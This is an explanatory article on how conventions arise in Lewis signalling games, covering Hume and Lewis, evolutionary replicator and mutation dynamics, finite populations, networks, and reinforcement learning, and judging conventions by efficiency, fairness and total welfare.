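# How learning agents settle on conventions in signalling games, and whether those conventions are good for society

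## Conventions, signalling games and three ways to judge an outcome

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each person follows because others do, though a different pattern could have worked instead. Drivers keep to the right in the United States and to the left in Britain, and either side works as long as everyone picks the same one. Words are also conventions, since almost any sound could have had any meaning. Philosophers and game theorists study how conventions arise among people who never agreed on them. One of their main tools is the signalling game, a mathematical model in which one agent knows something and sends a signal with no prior meaning, and another agent acts on that signal. The philosopher Brian Skyrms and others have shown that natural selection, imitation and simple trial-and-error learning can turn such signals into conventions. Whether those conventions are good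 for the people who follow them, or for anyone else, is a separate question.

### Hume's rowers and Lewis's definition

The idea goes back at least to the eighteenth century. David Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, describes two men who pull the oars of a boat together "tho' they have never given promises to each other". Each keeps time with the other because the boat moves only if both do. Hume thought that property, money and language began in much the same way. People leave one another's goods alone because each sees that he benefits from doing so as long as the others do the same. The rule gains force slowly, as people repeatedly experience the trouble that follows when they break it. He argued that promises could not have started these conventions, because promising is itself a convention.

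In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis rebuilt Hume's account with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He began with coordination problems, in which people's interests largely coincide and there are at least two ways to fit their actions together. One of his examples comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to cut out after three minutes. If both parties rang back, neither got through, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents settled on a rule that the original caller rings back. A rule that the other party rings back, or the older of the two, would have worked almost as well.

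On Lewis's first definition, a regularity is a convention in a population if, whenever the situation recurs, everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided that the others do. They must have this preference because general conformity is a proper coordination equilibrium. In a coordination equilibrium, nobody would have been better off if any one person, themselves or someone else, had acted differently. The equilibrium is "proper" if anyone who departs from it alone does strictly worse. Lewis's final version adds that some other regularity could have done the same job, and that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

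People therefore follow a convention mainly because they expect others to follow it. An American driver keeps right because she expects oncoming drivers to keep right, and they do so because they expect it of her. She may also reason about what they expect her to expect, though Lewis doubted that people often get past about the fourth level of such nested expectations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) records objections to nearly every clause of Lewis's definition. The most important amendment here is Robert Sugden and Peter Vanderschraaf's, which drops the requirement that each person want the others to conform. They were thinking of property customs in which the person who already holds a thing fights for it and the other person gives way. Each would prefer that the other always gave way, yet the custom is stable, it could have been different, and most people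 would call it a convention.

### The smallest signalling game

Lewis applied his account to signals, using the example of the sexton who hung lanterns in a belfry to let Paul Revere know whether the British soldiers were staying put, coming by land or coming by sea. *Signals* (Skyrms 2008) starts with the simplest game of this kind, which has two states, two signals and two acts. State 1 and state 2 are equally likely. The sender sees the state and sends signal A or signal B. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or act 2. Both players earn 1 if the act matches the state (act 1 in state 1, act 2 in state 2) and nothing otherwise.

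*Convention for One*, a paper on the conventions people keep with themselves, gives an everyday example. Kate, who often wakes at night, tips over her medicine bottle after taking her pill so that she will know later not to take another. She could just as well have used an upright bottle to mean "taken".

A sender's strategy specifies which signal to send in each state, and a receiver's strategy specifies which action to take after each signal. Each player therefore has four strategies. The table shows each player's average payoff for every pair of strategies.

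| Sender's plan | A: act 1, B: act 2 | A: act 2, B: act 1 | Always act 1 | Always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1: A, state 2: B | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| State 1: B, state 2: A | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always B | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Lewis called the two pairings with a payoff of 1 signalling systems. *Evolution of Signaling* (2013), a set of lecture slides, gives the general condition. The sender's plan f turns each state w into a signal, and the receiver's plan g turns each signal into an act. The two plans form a signalling system if g(f(w)) is the best act in each state w.

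A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In the signalling system in the top left corner, swapping the two signals lowers the sender's payoff from 1 to 0, and always sending the same signal lowers it to ½. The receiver faces the same losses. Since deviating alone always lowers the deviator's payoff, the equilibrium is strict, which is what Lewis meant by "proper".

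Now suppose the sender always sends A and the receiver always does act 1. Both earn ½, because act 1 is right half the time. Neither can gain or lose by changing strategy alone, because the receiver ignores the signal and the signal carries no information about the state. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but not a strict one. Game theorists call it pooling, because the sender uses the same signal in every state. The table contains four such equilibria, each pairing a constant sender with a constant receiver. (With three or more states there are also partial pooling equilibria, in which signals distinguish some states but not others.) Pooling fails Lewis's test for a convention because it is not strict, but a population can still end up in a pooling equilibrium and earn half of what it could.

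In the pairings with a payoff of 0, the sender's signals reveal the state perfectly and the receiver responds to them consistently, but the act is always wrong. As Skyrms points out, the amount of information in a signal does not by itself make communication successful. These pairings are not equilibria, because either player could raise the payoff from 0 to 1 by reversing their own plan.

### Why the first signals need another explanation

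When a game has two equally good signalling systems, Lewis thought people could arrive at one of them in three ways. They may agree on one, follow precedent, or choose the one that is salient, meaning that it stands out. Lewis took the idea of salience from the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed that it can be surprisingly effective. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York without having arranged it, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station.

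Skyrms objected that none of this can explain the first signals. People need a language to reach an agreement, as Lewis conceded, and Bertrand Russell had already mocked the idea of "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" deciding to call a cow a cow. Precedent requires that somebody has already succeeded. In the game above, neither signalling system is salient, because swapping A and B in both players' plans turns one system into the other and leaves every payoff unchanged. Skyrms also asked how, when one option does stand out, it could become common knowledge that everybody would choose it.

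Lewis's agents already have beliefs about one another's beliefs, which, as the *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* observes, limited the model's appeal to philosophers who wanted to explain meaning in natural terms. Bacteria also exchange signals, and vervet monkeys have different calls for different predators. Monkeys that hear the calls take cover in the underbrush from an eagle but climb a tree to escape a leopard. Skyrms argued that calling such systems innate does not help much, since one then has to explain how they evolved. The theory needs a process that starts from meaningless signals and ends in a signalling system without any foresight by the agents. He proposed two candidates, selection among inherited or imitated behaviours and learning by trial and error. In both, small accidents at the start can tip a symmetrical situation towards one system or the other.

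Sugden has replied that learning still depends on salience. Anyone who learns from experience has to extrapolate from past cases, and the same cases fit many different patterns. Two learners will converge only if they tend to notice the same ones. The reply has force, because in Skyrms's simplest learning models the modeller fixes in advance which states and which signals the agents can tell apart. But a shared tendency to classify things in the same way is much less than common knowledge, and two animals of one species may have it without thinking about each other's minds. Sugden's argument thus restores a modest version of salience but doesn't answer the objection to common knowledge. That objection concerns only how conventions begin, so even if it is correct, Lewis could still be right about what conventions are.

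### Conventions and social norms

Conventions and social norms can differ, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. A social norm is a convention or rule that people back with approval, disapproval or punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes the two by whether self-interest is enough to make people comply. Someone who expects everyone around her to use a certain sign language has every reason to use it too, but if she expects them to cooperate, she may do best by cheating. This happens in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. A norm therefore has to give people a motive to comply that the situation itself doesn't provide.

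The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes that motive in terms of two expectations. People follow a norm if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should, and may punish them if they don't. In an experiment with Erte Xiao, she told participants who were dividing money with a stranger what earlier participants had done, what earlier participants had said one ought to do, or both. Each kind of message influenced how much people gave, but when the two conflicted, only the message about actual behaviour had an effect. Norms depend heavily on the same expectation of conformity that sustains a convention, at least in that setting.

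A rough test of whether a practice is a convention is whether people would continue it without approval or punishment. Lewis applied this test to driving on the right. The highway patrol will fine an American who drives on the left, but if everyone else drove on the left, he would too, whether or not the patrol would fine him. Keeping right is therefore a convention that also carries a sanction. Lewis also thought that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one disappoints others and invites reproach. Margaret Gilbert replied that this need not happen, since rational people could keep up a convention for years without feeling that anyone *ought* to follow it.

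### Three standards

A convention is not necessarily good just because it exists or people enforce it. We might want to know at least three things about it.

One is whether the convention is the best available to the people who take part in it, in the sense that no other equilibrium would make some of them better off and none worse off. Signalling systems pass and pooling fails. Lewis's own example of a failure comes from Rousseau. Hunters who stay together can catch a stag and eat well, but if even one of them leaves, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. If everyone expects everyone else to go off after rabbits, then chasing rabbits is each hunter's best choice, and all of them eat badly. Lewis counted this as a convention all the same. (Seumas Miller disputes the label, on the ground that a rabbit hunter does not care what the others hunt.)

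Another way to judge a convention is by whether it shares its gains fairly among the participants. Suppose two friends want to dine together, but one prefers Luigi's and the other Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 2 if they meet at their own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other restaurant, and 0 if they miss each other. Always going to Luigi's is an equilibrium, and so is always going to Fabio's. Nobody can improve on either without hurting one of the friends, but each favours the same friend every time. In a third equilibrium, each friend chooses independently at random, going to their favourite two times in three. This treats them alike, but they miss each other so often that each averages only ⅔, less than the 1 that the disadvantaged friend gets from a fixed restaurant. If they let one coin toss decide where they both go, each averages 1½. This is an example of a correlated convention,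 in which people act on a shared cue.

The remaining standard is total welfare, the sum of what everyone gains and loses, including outsiders, who are affected by the interaction but choose no act in it. In one of Lewis's examples of convention, a few large firms dare not fix prices openly, because that would be illegal, so they follow a price leader, each changing its price when the leader does. This convention may serve the firms very well, but Lewis's definition does not take their customers' preferences into account. In a later definition, however, Hume required that a convention tend "to public utility", a condition that a pricing arrangement of this sort would be unlikely to meet.

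Adding up welfare across people assumes that their gains and losses can be measured on a common scale. Lewis took care to avoid this assumption when he classified games, and the definition of an equilibrium does not need it. Relying on it is a drawback, but without some comparison of this kind nobody can weigh a benefit to people inside a convention against a harm to people outside it.

A convention can be the best one available to its participants and still lower total welfare. The participants' payoffs include only their own gains and losses, and outsiders may lose more than the participants together gain.

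## Selection and imitation in populations

Suppose that many senders and receivers with different plans meet at random and play the signalling game. Plans that earn more than average spread, because their users have more offspring or because others copy them. In 1996 Skyrms wrote that "the emergence of meaning is a moral certainty" under this process, but he withdrew the claim in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*. The claim holds for the game with two equally likely states, but a population can get stuck before it reaches a signalling system if one state is more common than the other or if there are more than two states.

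### The replicator equations

The standard model of selection is the replicator dynamics. In the one-population version every individual sometimes sends and sometimes receives, so a strategy combines a sender's plan with a receiver's plan. The share xᵢ of the population that uses strategy i changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

Here uᵢ is the average payoff of strategy i against a randomly chosen member of the population, and ū is the average payoff of the whole population. The bracket is positive when a strategy does better than average, so the strategy's share grows. The factor xᵢ reflects that growth also depends on how many individuals already use the strategy, so a strategy that nobody uses stays unused. The game with two states has 16 strategies of this kind, and the game with three has 729.

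If senders and receivers form separate populations, each has its own equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ (vⱼ − v̄)

Now xᵢ is the share of senders with plan i, and yⱼ is the share of receivers with plan j. The payoff uᵢ depends on the current mix of receivers, and vⱼ depends on the current mix of senders. The average payoffs are ū for senders and v̄ for receivers.

In the game with two equally likely states, one signalling system uses A for state 1 and B for state 2 ("A for 1"), and the other does the reverse ("B for 1"). Suppose 60% of senders and 60% of receivers follow A for 1 and everyone else follows B for 1. An A-for-1 sender succeeds with 60% of receivers and earns 0.6, while a B-for-1 sender earns 0.4. The average sender payoff is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The share of A-for-1 senders therefore grows at the rate 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.52) = 0.048, as does the share of A-for-1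 receivers, and the majority's advantage increases as it grows.

The equations come from biology, but they can also describe imitation. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, points to a model by Björnstedt and Weibull in which people copy others who have done well. Strategies with higher payoffs always grow faster in that model, and under particular assumptions about how people copy, the model becomes the replicator equation. Whether the equations describe biological selection or imitation, the population must be large enough for chance in who meets whom to average out.

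### Why the average payoff never falls

In a Lewis signalling game the sender and the receiver always get the same payoff, so the two populations have the same average. Call it W. Working out how W changes as the shares change gives

dW/dt = Σ xᵢ (uᵢ − W)² + Σ yⱼ (vⱼ − W)²

The two sums are the variances of payoffs among senders and among receivers. A variance cannot be negative, so W never falls. It stops rising only when all the plans in use within each population earn the same payoff. In the example above, each variance is 0.0096, so W rises at a rate of 0.0192.

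W is called a potential function for this process because, under a suitable measure of distance, the population always moves in the direction in which W rises most steeply. The population cannot cycle, since W would have to fall for it to return to an earlier state. Every path therefore converges to a point where selection no longer changes the population.

That point need not be the best one. A population may stop at a local maximum of W, where every small change leaves the average the same or lower, even if W is higher elsewhere. The argument also assumes that sender and receiver have identical payoffs, and W does not include anyone else's payoffs.

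### Two equally likely states

Huttegger proved that with two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a signalling system. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible populations, so a randomly chosen start has probability zero of being one of them. In simulations reported in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2009), every run ended in a signalling system.

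Pooling fails here because a few newcomers can always disrupt it. If all senders always send A and all receivers always do act 1, everyone earns ½. A few A-for-1 senders and A-for-1 receivers who join this population also earn ½ against the natives, but they earn 1 when they meet each other. Their average is slightly higher, so they spread.

A population split evenly between the two signalling systems also stays as it is, with an average payoff of ½, but if either system gains even a slight majority, the population moves towards that system. By symmetry, the two systems have equally large basins of attraction, and which one a population reaches depends only on where it starts.

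### When one state is common

Now suppose state 1 occurs 90% of the time and state 2 the other 10%. A receiver who ignores the signal and always does act 1 earns 0.9. Suppose all receivers do this, while a fraction a of the senders always send A and the rest always send B.

If a few A-for-1 receivers appear, they do act 1 when they hear A, which is right 90% of the time, and act 2 when they hear B, which is right only 10% of the time, because each sender sends the same signal whatever the state. Their average payoff is 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), where a is the share of senders who send A. This is 0.5 if the senders are evenly split, and it is below the 0.9 they would get by always doing act 1 unless every sender sends A. B-for-1 receivers also average less than 0.9 unless every sender sends B.

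Senders who start to distinguish the states gain nothing either, because receivers ignore their signals. Selection therefore removes attentive receivers before there are enough informative senders to make attention worthwhile. When the states were equally likely, the same newcomers also earned ½ against a mixed population, but so did everyone else.

Huttegger proved that some region of starting points leads to pooling whenever the two states differ in probability at all. In his simulations, when one state was nearly certain, almost as many starting points missed the signalling systems as reached them. Jäger (2008), in *Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals*, found that selection can also stop short of the best outcome when events differ in probability and signals are costly.

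The more likely this failure is, the less it lowers the average payoff. At 90% the population loses 0.1 compared with perfect signalling, and at 99% it would lose only 0.01. These figures assume that a correct response is worth the same in both states. As Skyrms points out, predators may be rare, but ignoring them is harmful. If a correct response to state 2 were worth 9 instead of 1, then at 90% each state would contribute 0.9 to a perfect signaller's average payoff. The game would then be equivalent to the one with equally likely states, and almost every start would again lead to signalling.

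### Three or more states

With three states, three signals and three acts, populations can get stuck in a partial pooling equilibrium even when the states are equally likely. The table shows one such equilibrium, in which x and y can be read either as probabilities or as the shares of senders and receivers who follow different plans.

| State | Signal | Receiver's act | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
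| 1 | A | Act 1 with probability y, act 2 with probability 1 − y | y |
| 2 | A | Act 1 with probability y, act 2 with probability 1 − y | 1 − y |
| 3 | B with probability x, C with probability 1 − x | Act 3 | 1 |

The average payoff is (y + (1 − y) + 1)/3 = ⅔ for any x and y, compared with ⅓ under total pooling and 1 in a signalling system. Signal A is ambiguous between states 1 and 2, while B and C are synonyms for state 3, so one signal is wasted.

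The population could repair this if everyone used B for state 2, but a few newcomers who try it can die out. Suppose they use A for state 1, B for state 2 and C for state 3. Against native receivers, the new senders succeed with probability y in state 1, never in state 2 (because natives take B to mean state 3) and always in state 3, so they average (1 + y)/3. The new receivers average (2 − x)/3 against native senders. If x and y are both ½, each kind of newcomer averages ½ and dies out, because the natives average ⅔.

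The repair works only at the four corners of the square, where x and y are each 0 or 1. If x = 0 and y = 1, for example, native senders never use B and native receivers never do act 2. The newcomers then do as well against the natives as the natives do against each other, and they do better among themselves. A different signalling system displaces the natives at each corner. None of these systems can displace a mixture of plans inside the square, because each does badly against part of the mixture.

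The economist Christina Pawlowitsch worked out which imperfect codes can survive in this way (*Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, 2006, a working paper that became *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, 2008). Pawlowitsch found that a stable code may contain both ambiguous signals and synonyms. But it cannot have both an unused signal and a state that receivers never infer, since a mutant could connect the two without doing worse. It also cannot use two signals that are both shared between the same two states.

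In simulations with random starting shares, about 4.7% of populations ended in partial pooling and the rest in signalling systems. A population in partial pooling earns a third less than it could, but this outcome was rare enough that the average payoff over all starts was about 0.98 out of a possible 1. The 4.7% figure depends on drawing the starting shares at random with every plan present, and a real population may not begin that way.

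### What mutation changes

Selection has no effect on movement within the square of partial pooling equilibria, because every point there pays the same. The same is true along the line of pooling equilibria in the game with unequal states. Small forces that the replicator equation leaves out can therefore decide what happens. Huttegger observed that random drift could carry a population to a corner of the square, where a signalling system can invade. Mutation, or occasional experimentation if people are imitating each other, adds a term to each equation:

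dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (uᵢ − ū) + ε(1 − nxᵢ)

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ (vⱼ − v̄) + δ(1 − myⱼ)

Senders have n possible plans, receivers have m, and the two mutation rates are ε and δ. The new terms push each plan's share toward an equal split.

In 2008, Josef Hofbauer and Huttegger showed that the two-state game with mutation still has a potential function, W + ε Σ log xᵢ + δ Σ log yⱼ, so every path still converges. The logarithms fall without limit as a share approaches zero, so every plan stays in use and communication is never quite perfect. With two equally likely states and a mutation rate of 1%, about 98.7% of each population follows the winning signalling system. Pooling shrinks to a single point where all plans are equally common, and that point is unstable unless the mutation rate reaches one third.

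When the states are unequal, the result depends on which side mutates more. Near the pooling point, mutation among receivers keeps up a supply of individuals who respond to signals, and their presence rewards senders who distinguish the states. Mutation among senders pushes them back towards an uninformative mixture. If p is the probability of the more common state and both rates are small, a linear approximation near the pooling point shows that pooling is stable when

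δ/ε < 4(2p − 1)² / (1 + (2p − 1)²)

With equal mutation rates, pooling becomes stable once p passes about 0.79, which agrees with the value between 0.78 and 0.79 that Skyrms reports from Hofbauer and Huttegger's work. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, pooling is never stable. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the receivers' rate has to exceed the senders' by a factor of about 1.56 for signalling to be assured. (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, count equal rates as sufficient for signalling without mentioning this limit on p.)

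Hofbauer and Huttegger (2015) showed in *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* that, with three equally likely states and mutation, the resting points near partial pooling are unstable, while those near signalling systems are stable. In simulations by Huttegger and colleagues with mutation rates of 1% and 0.1%, every population ended close to a signalling system.

However, a population could spend a long time in partial pooling before leaving. At a mutation rate of 1%, departures from the partial pooling point grow at a rate of only about 0.003 per unit of time, whereas populations in the two-state game with the same mutation rate approach a signalling system at rates of roughly 0.5 to 1.

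### Small populations

Luck matters in a small population, and the Moran process is a common way to model it. The number of individuals, N, stays fixed. At each step everyone plays against everyone else, and an individual with an average payoff of u has fitness 1 − w + wu, where w, between 0 and 1, measures how much the game affects reproduction. Then one randomly chosen individual dies, and a newcomer adopts the strategy of an individual picked with probability proportional to fitness. Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over and nothing can change after that.

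Suppose everyone uses strategy j and a single mutant switches to i. The probability that i takes over the whole population is

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ Πₗ gₗ/fₗ)

Here fₗ is the fitness of someone using i when l individuals do so, and gₗ is the fitness of someone still using j. The product runs from l = 1 to k, and the sum from k = 1 to N − 1. If the mutation makes no difference to fitness, every ratio is 1, the sum is N − 1, and ρ is 1/N, which is the chance that any single individual's strategy takes over by luck alone.

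In a 2007 paper on finite populations, Pawlowitsch found that when selection is weak (w close to zero), perfectly informative strategies are the only ones that no mutant can replace with a probability greater than 1/N. For every other shared code, selection favours at least one mutant. She concluded that finite populations choose an optimal language.

Her test compares codes that have already taken over, so it does not measure how often a mixed population settles on a good one. Huttegger and colleagues simulated this process with three equally likely states and separate populations of senders and receivers. The table gives the share of runs that ended in or near a signalling system.

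| Size of each population | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.4% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 41.4% | 62.9% | 79.5% |

Without mutation, populations of 100 usually failed. Useful plans can die out by chance before their counterparts in the other population become common, and nothing brings them back. This doesn't contradict Pawlowitsch's result, which is about populations where new mutants keep arriving.

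Mutation makes signalling systems more common at every population size, but it also adds errors. In runs that ended near a signalling system, the average payoff was about 0.98 with 1% mutation and about 0.905 with 5%. In populations of 10,000, the errors outweigh the benefit. The average over all runs falls from about 0.98 without mutation, counting ⅔ for each run that got stuck, to about 0.90 with 5% mutation. In populations of 100, by contrast, 1% mutation raises the average from at most 0.80 to roughly 0.85.

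Fox, Touri and Shamma (2013), in *Dynamics in atomic signaling games*, obtained a stronger result from a different rule of imitation. Their model is "atomic", meaning that it has a finite number of separate players. From time to time each player reconsiders their language (their plans for sending and receiving). With probability 1 − ε they copy whoever is doing best, and with probability ε they switch at random to a similar language. Fox and colleagues proved that the stochastically stable states are exactly those in which everyone shares one of the most efficient languages. When ε is small, the population spends nearly all its time in these states.

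The proof works by counting the mutations needed to move from one language to another. Suppose everyone sends A in states 1 and 2 and B in state 3, and takes A to mean state 1 and both B and C to mean state 3. One mutant then begins to use C for state 2, both as sender and as receiver. It still ties for the best payoff, because the others already failed in state 2 and never send C. The other players may therefore happen to copy it, and once they all do, communication is perfect. Going from an efficient language to a worse one takes at least two mutations, which is far less likely than one when ε is small.

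An infinite population can stay in partial pooling because its mixture of plans keeps every signal in use. In a finite population, copying eventually removes the mixture and leaves a weakness that a mutant can exploit. However, the theorem describes the very long run, and the right mutation takes longer to appear when mutations are rarer. The population also does not keep one language forever. In a simulation with ten players and a high mutation rate of 0.2, it moved between the six efficient languages.

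### Networks and coexisting codes

All these models assume that individuals meet at random. Skyrms considered what happens if an individual meets its own type with probability e and otherwise meets someone at random. Suppose one state has probability 0.8, and the natives ignore signals and always do the act that suits that state. Half of the natives always send one signal, and the other half always send the other. Natives earn 0.8. A rare signaller earns 1 with its own type and 0.65 with natives, averaged over the sender and receiver roles. Its payoff of e + 0.65(1 − e) exceeds 0.8 when e is above about 0.43, so signalling can then invade.

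If individuals can choose their partners, a population may not need a common code. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2022), in *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks*, simulated 100 agents who played the game with two equally likely states and learned from reward both whom to visit and which strategy to use. Over a million rounds, the agents sorted themselves into groups whose members communicated almost perfectly with each other. In 1,000 runs, no agent settled mainly on pooling.

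Some groups used signal A for state 1 and others used B. A hybrid group also formed in 87% of runs. Some of its members send A for state 1 but interpret B as state 1, and the others do the reverse. Members always understand the opposite type and always misunderstand their own, so they learn to visit only the opposite type. Such a group could not last in a large population where agents meet at random. In the game with three states, 71% of agents belonged to hybrid groups.

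Each agent thus earns nearly the maximum, although an A-for-1 agent and a B-for-1 agent would earn nothing if they met. This hardly lowers the agents' payoffs, because they can freely avoid incompatible partners. Separate codes would do much more harm where people have to deal with strangers. They also shut out eavesdroppers, who learn nothing about the state from a hybrid group's signal if they don't know who sent it.

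## Learning from reward alone

Two individuals who repeatedly play the signalling game with each other can arrive at a code without selection or copying. They only need a tendency to repeat whatever has been rewarded. Such learners have no beliefs about each other and may not realise that they are playing a game. With two equally likely states, they are certain to end up in a signalling system. In larger games they can settle permanently on a code that wastes some of its signals, and how often this happens depends heavily on what they remember.

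### How an accident becomes a habit

The standard model is Roth–Erev learning, which Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed as a realistic account of how people behave in games and tested in experiments. Each option starts with a weight of 1. The learner chooses an option with probability proportional to its weight, then adds the payoff to that option's weight.

Urns of marked balls can model this kind of learning. In the game with two states, the sender has an urn for each state, with balls marked A and B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls marked act 1 and act 2. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. When a state occurs, the sender draws a ball from that state's urn and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball from that signal's urn and performs the act marked on it. Both put their balls back, and if the act matches the state, each adds another ball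 of the same kind to the same urn. Otherwise they add nothing.

The table shows one way the first rounds could go. Each pair of numbers shows how many balls of each kind are in an urn after the round, with A listed before B and act 1 before act 2.

| Round | What happens | State 1 urn | State 2 urn | Signal A urn | Signal B urn | Chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 50.0% |
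| 1 | State 2, signal A, act 2: success | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 51.4% |
| 2 | State 1, signal A, act 2: failure | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 51.4% |
| 3 | State 1, signal B, act 1: success | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 55.6% |
| 4 | State 2, signal A, act 2: success | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 1 | 58.7% |

The sender drew signal A in round 1 by luck. After that success, the sender uses A for state 2 two times in three, and the receiver responds to A with act 2 two times in three. B is now the better signal for state 1, though nobody has used it yet, because it would succeed half the time and A only one time in three. If state 1 had come up in round 1 and the receiver had answered A with act 1, the urns would have started to lean towards the opposite code.

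Early luck matters most because each new ball changes the proportions less than the last. If an urn holds two balls, one of each type, adding another ball raises its type's share from a half to two thirds, but adding one to an urn of a thousand makes almost no difference.

### Why two-state learners escape pooling

In 2009, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that these learners' success rate approaches 100% with probability one. Each of the two signalling systems emerges with probability ½. If the urns start with other numbers of balls, these odds change, but the learners still reach one of the two systems.

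The proof uses the fact that sender and receiver always add balls together, so the receiver's numbers mirror the sender's. Four numbers then describe the whole process. Let a and b be the numbers of A and B balls in the state 1 urn, and c and d the same numbers in the state 2 urn. The chance of success in the next round is

½ + (ad − bc)² / [2(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

After round 4 above, ad − bc is 1 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −5 and the four sums multiply to 144, which gives ½ + 25/288, or 58.7%. The chance never falls below ½, and it equals ½ only if ad = bc, which means that both urns contain A and B in the same proportion. This is pooling, because the signal then carries no information about the state.

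At a pooling point, the proportions don't change on average. But each success adds a ball, which shifts them slightly, and once ad − bc differs from zero, it tends to move further from zero. Argiento and colleagues showed that the process has zero probability of staying near pooling forever. After n rounds, chance can still carry it about 1/√n away from pooling, and from there it has at least some fixed positive probability of never coming back close. These opportunities to escape keep recurring.

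This argument fails where one signal has almost dropped out of use, because the random movements there become too weak. For that case the proof compares the process to a Pólya urn, in which every ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The share of each colour settles at a random value strictly between 0 and 1. The comparison shows that both signals keep a positive share of the successes, so neither dies out.

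The theorem concerns play that goes on forever, but most pairs learn much sooner. Barrett (2006) ran 1,000 pairs for a million rounds each in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, and the success rate was typically above 99.9%. Three pairs were still below 80%, but they also eventually approached a signalling system. The proof requires the states to be equally likely. When one state is more common, simulated learners sometimes come to ignore the signal and always do the act that suits that state, as populations can under the replicator dynamics.

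### Synonyms and bottlenecks

Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, extended the analysis to any number of equally likely states and any number of signals. They proved that the expected payoff tends to rise from one round to the next and, because it cannot exceed 1, converges with probability one. However, it may converge to less than the maximum.

The result can be described using a diagram with a dot for every state and every signal. A line joins a state to a signal if the learners keep using that signal for that state forever. Learning has a positive probability of ending at a given diagram if every dot has a line and every connected piece contains either just one state or just one signal. A piece can therefore be a state with several synonyms or a bottleneck, where several states share one signal, but not both. Suppose the learners use both A and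 B for state 1 but only B for state 2. In state 1, A then always succeeds but B only sometimes does, so A balls pile up faster and the learners gradually stop using B for that state.

With two states and two signals, only the signalling systems meet the condition. With four of each, the following code also meets it.

| State | Signal | Receiver's act | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Act 1 | 1 |
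| 2 | B or C | Act 2 | 1 |
| 3 | D | Act 3 with probability y, act 4 with probability 1 − y | y |
| 4 | D | Act 3 with probability y, act 4 with probability 1 − y | 1 − y |

The average payoff is (1 + 1 + y + 1 − y)/4 = ¾, so the learners lose a quarter of what they could earn. Each connected piece adds 1 to the sum in brackets, whatever its shape, so the average payoff is the number of pieces divided by the number of states, here three divided by four.

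The theorem shows that such codes can be permanent, but not how common they are. In Barrett's simulations with equally likely states, 9.6% of pairs failed to reach a signalling system with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. The failed four-state pairs had success rates of about 75%, as the calculation predicts, and most of the failed eight-state pairs had rates between 75% and 87.5%. Longer runs hardly helped, as 19 of 100 four-state pairs still had not reached a signalling system after 100 million rounds.

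The ball counts from one failed three-state run show why. The sender's urn for state 1 held 186,293 balls for one signal and 146,829 for a synonym, while states 2 and 3 shared the remaining signal. To repair the code, the sender would have to start using the synonym for state 3, and the receiver would have to respond to it with act 3. Each had one ball for this choice in an urn of well over 100,000. The chance of drawing both was about one in 19 billion each time state 3 occurred, and a success would have added only one more ball to each urn.

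Barrett never saw a pair settle on a success rate below ½ and conjectured that none would in any game with at least as many signals as states. Hu and colleagues' theorem implies that the conjecture is false. With eight states and eight signals, one state could have seven signals to itself while the other seven states share the eighth. The diagram of this arrangement has two pieces, so its success rate is ¼. By the theorem, a pair has a positive probability of settling on it, though Barrett's results suggest that this probability is tiny.

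Spare signals make failure much rarer. In runs of 200 pairs, adding one signal to the three-state game cut failures from about 12% to 1.5%, and with two added Barrett saw none. Failure is more common when some states occur more often than others. When one state occurred 60% of the time and the other two 20% each, only 12 of 100 pairs reached a signalling system. When the states occurred 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, none did.

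### Rules with other kinds of memory

An urn learner gets stuck because it never forgets a success, even one that came from a poor code. Several other learning rules keep less information about past successes, or arrange the same information differently.

| Rule | What each agent remembers | Result with more than two states |
|---|---|---|
| Urn learning | Total past reward for every option | Proof that it can stop short of a signalling system |
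| Urn learning with forgetting | The same totals, reduced over time or after failures | Fewer failures in simulations |
| Win-stay/lose-randomize | The last choice for each state or signal | Proof that it reaches a signalling system with probability one |
| Win-stay/lose-shift with inertia | The last choice and how often it has just failed | The same, with one exception |
| Probe-and-adjust | The last choice and what it paid | The same |
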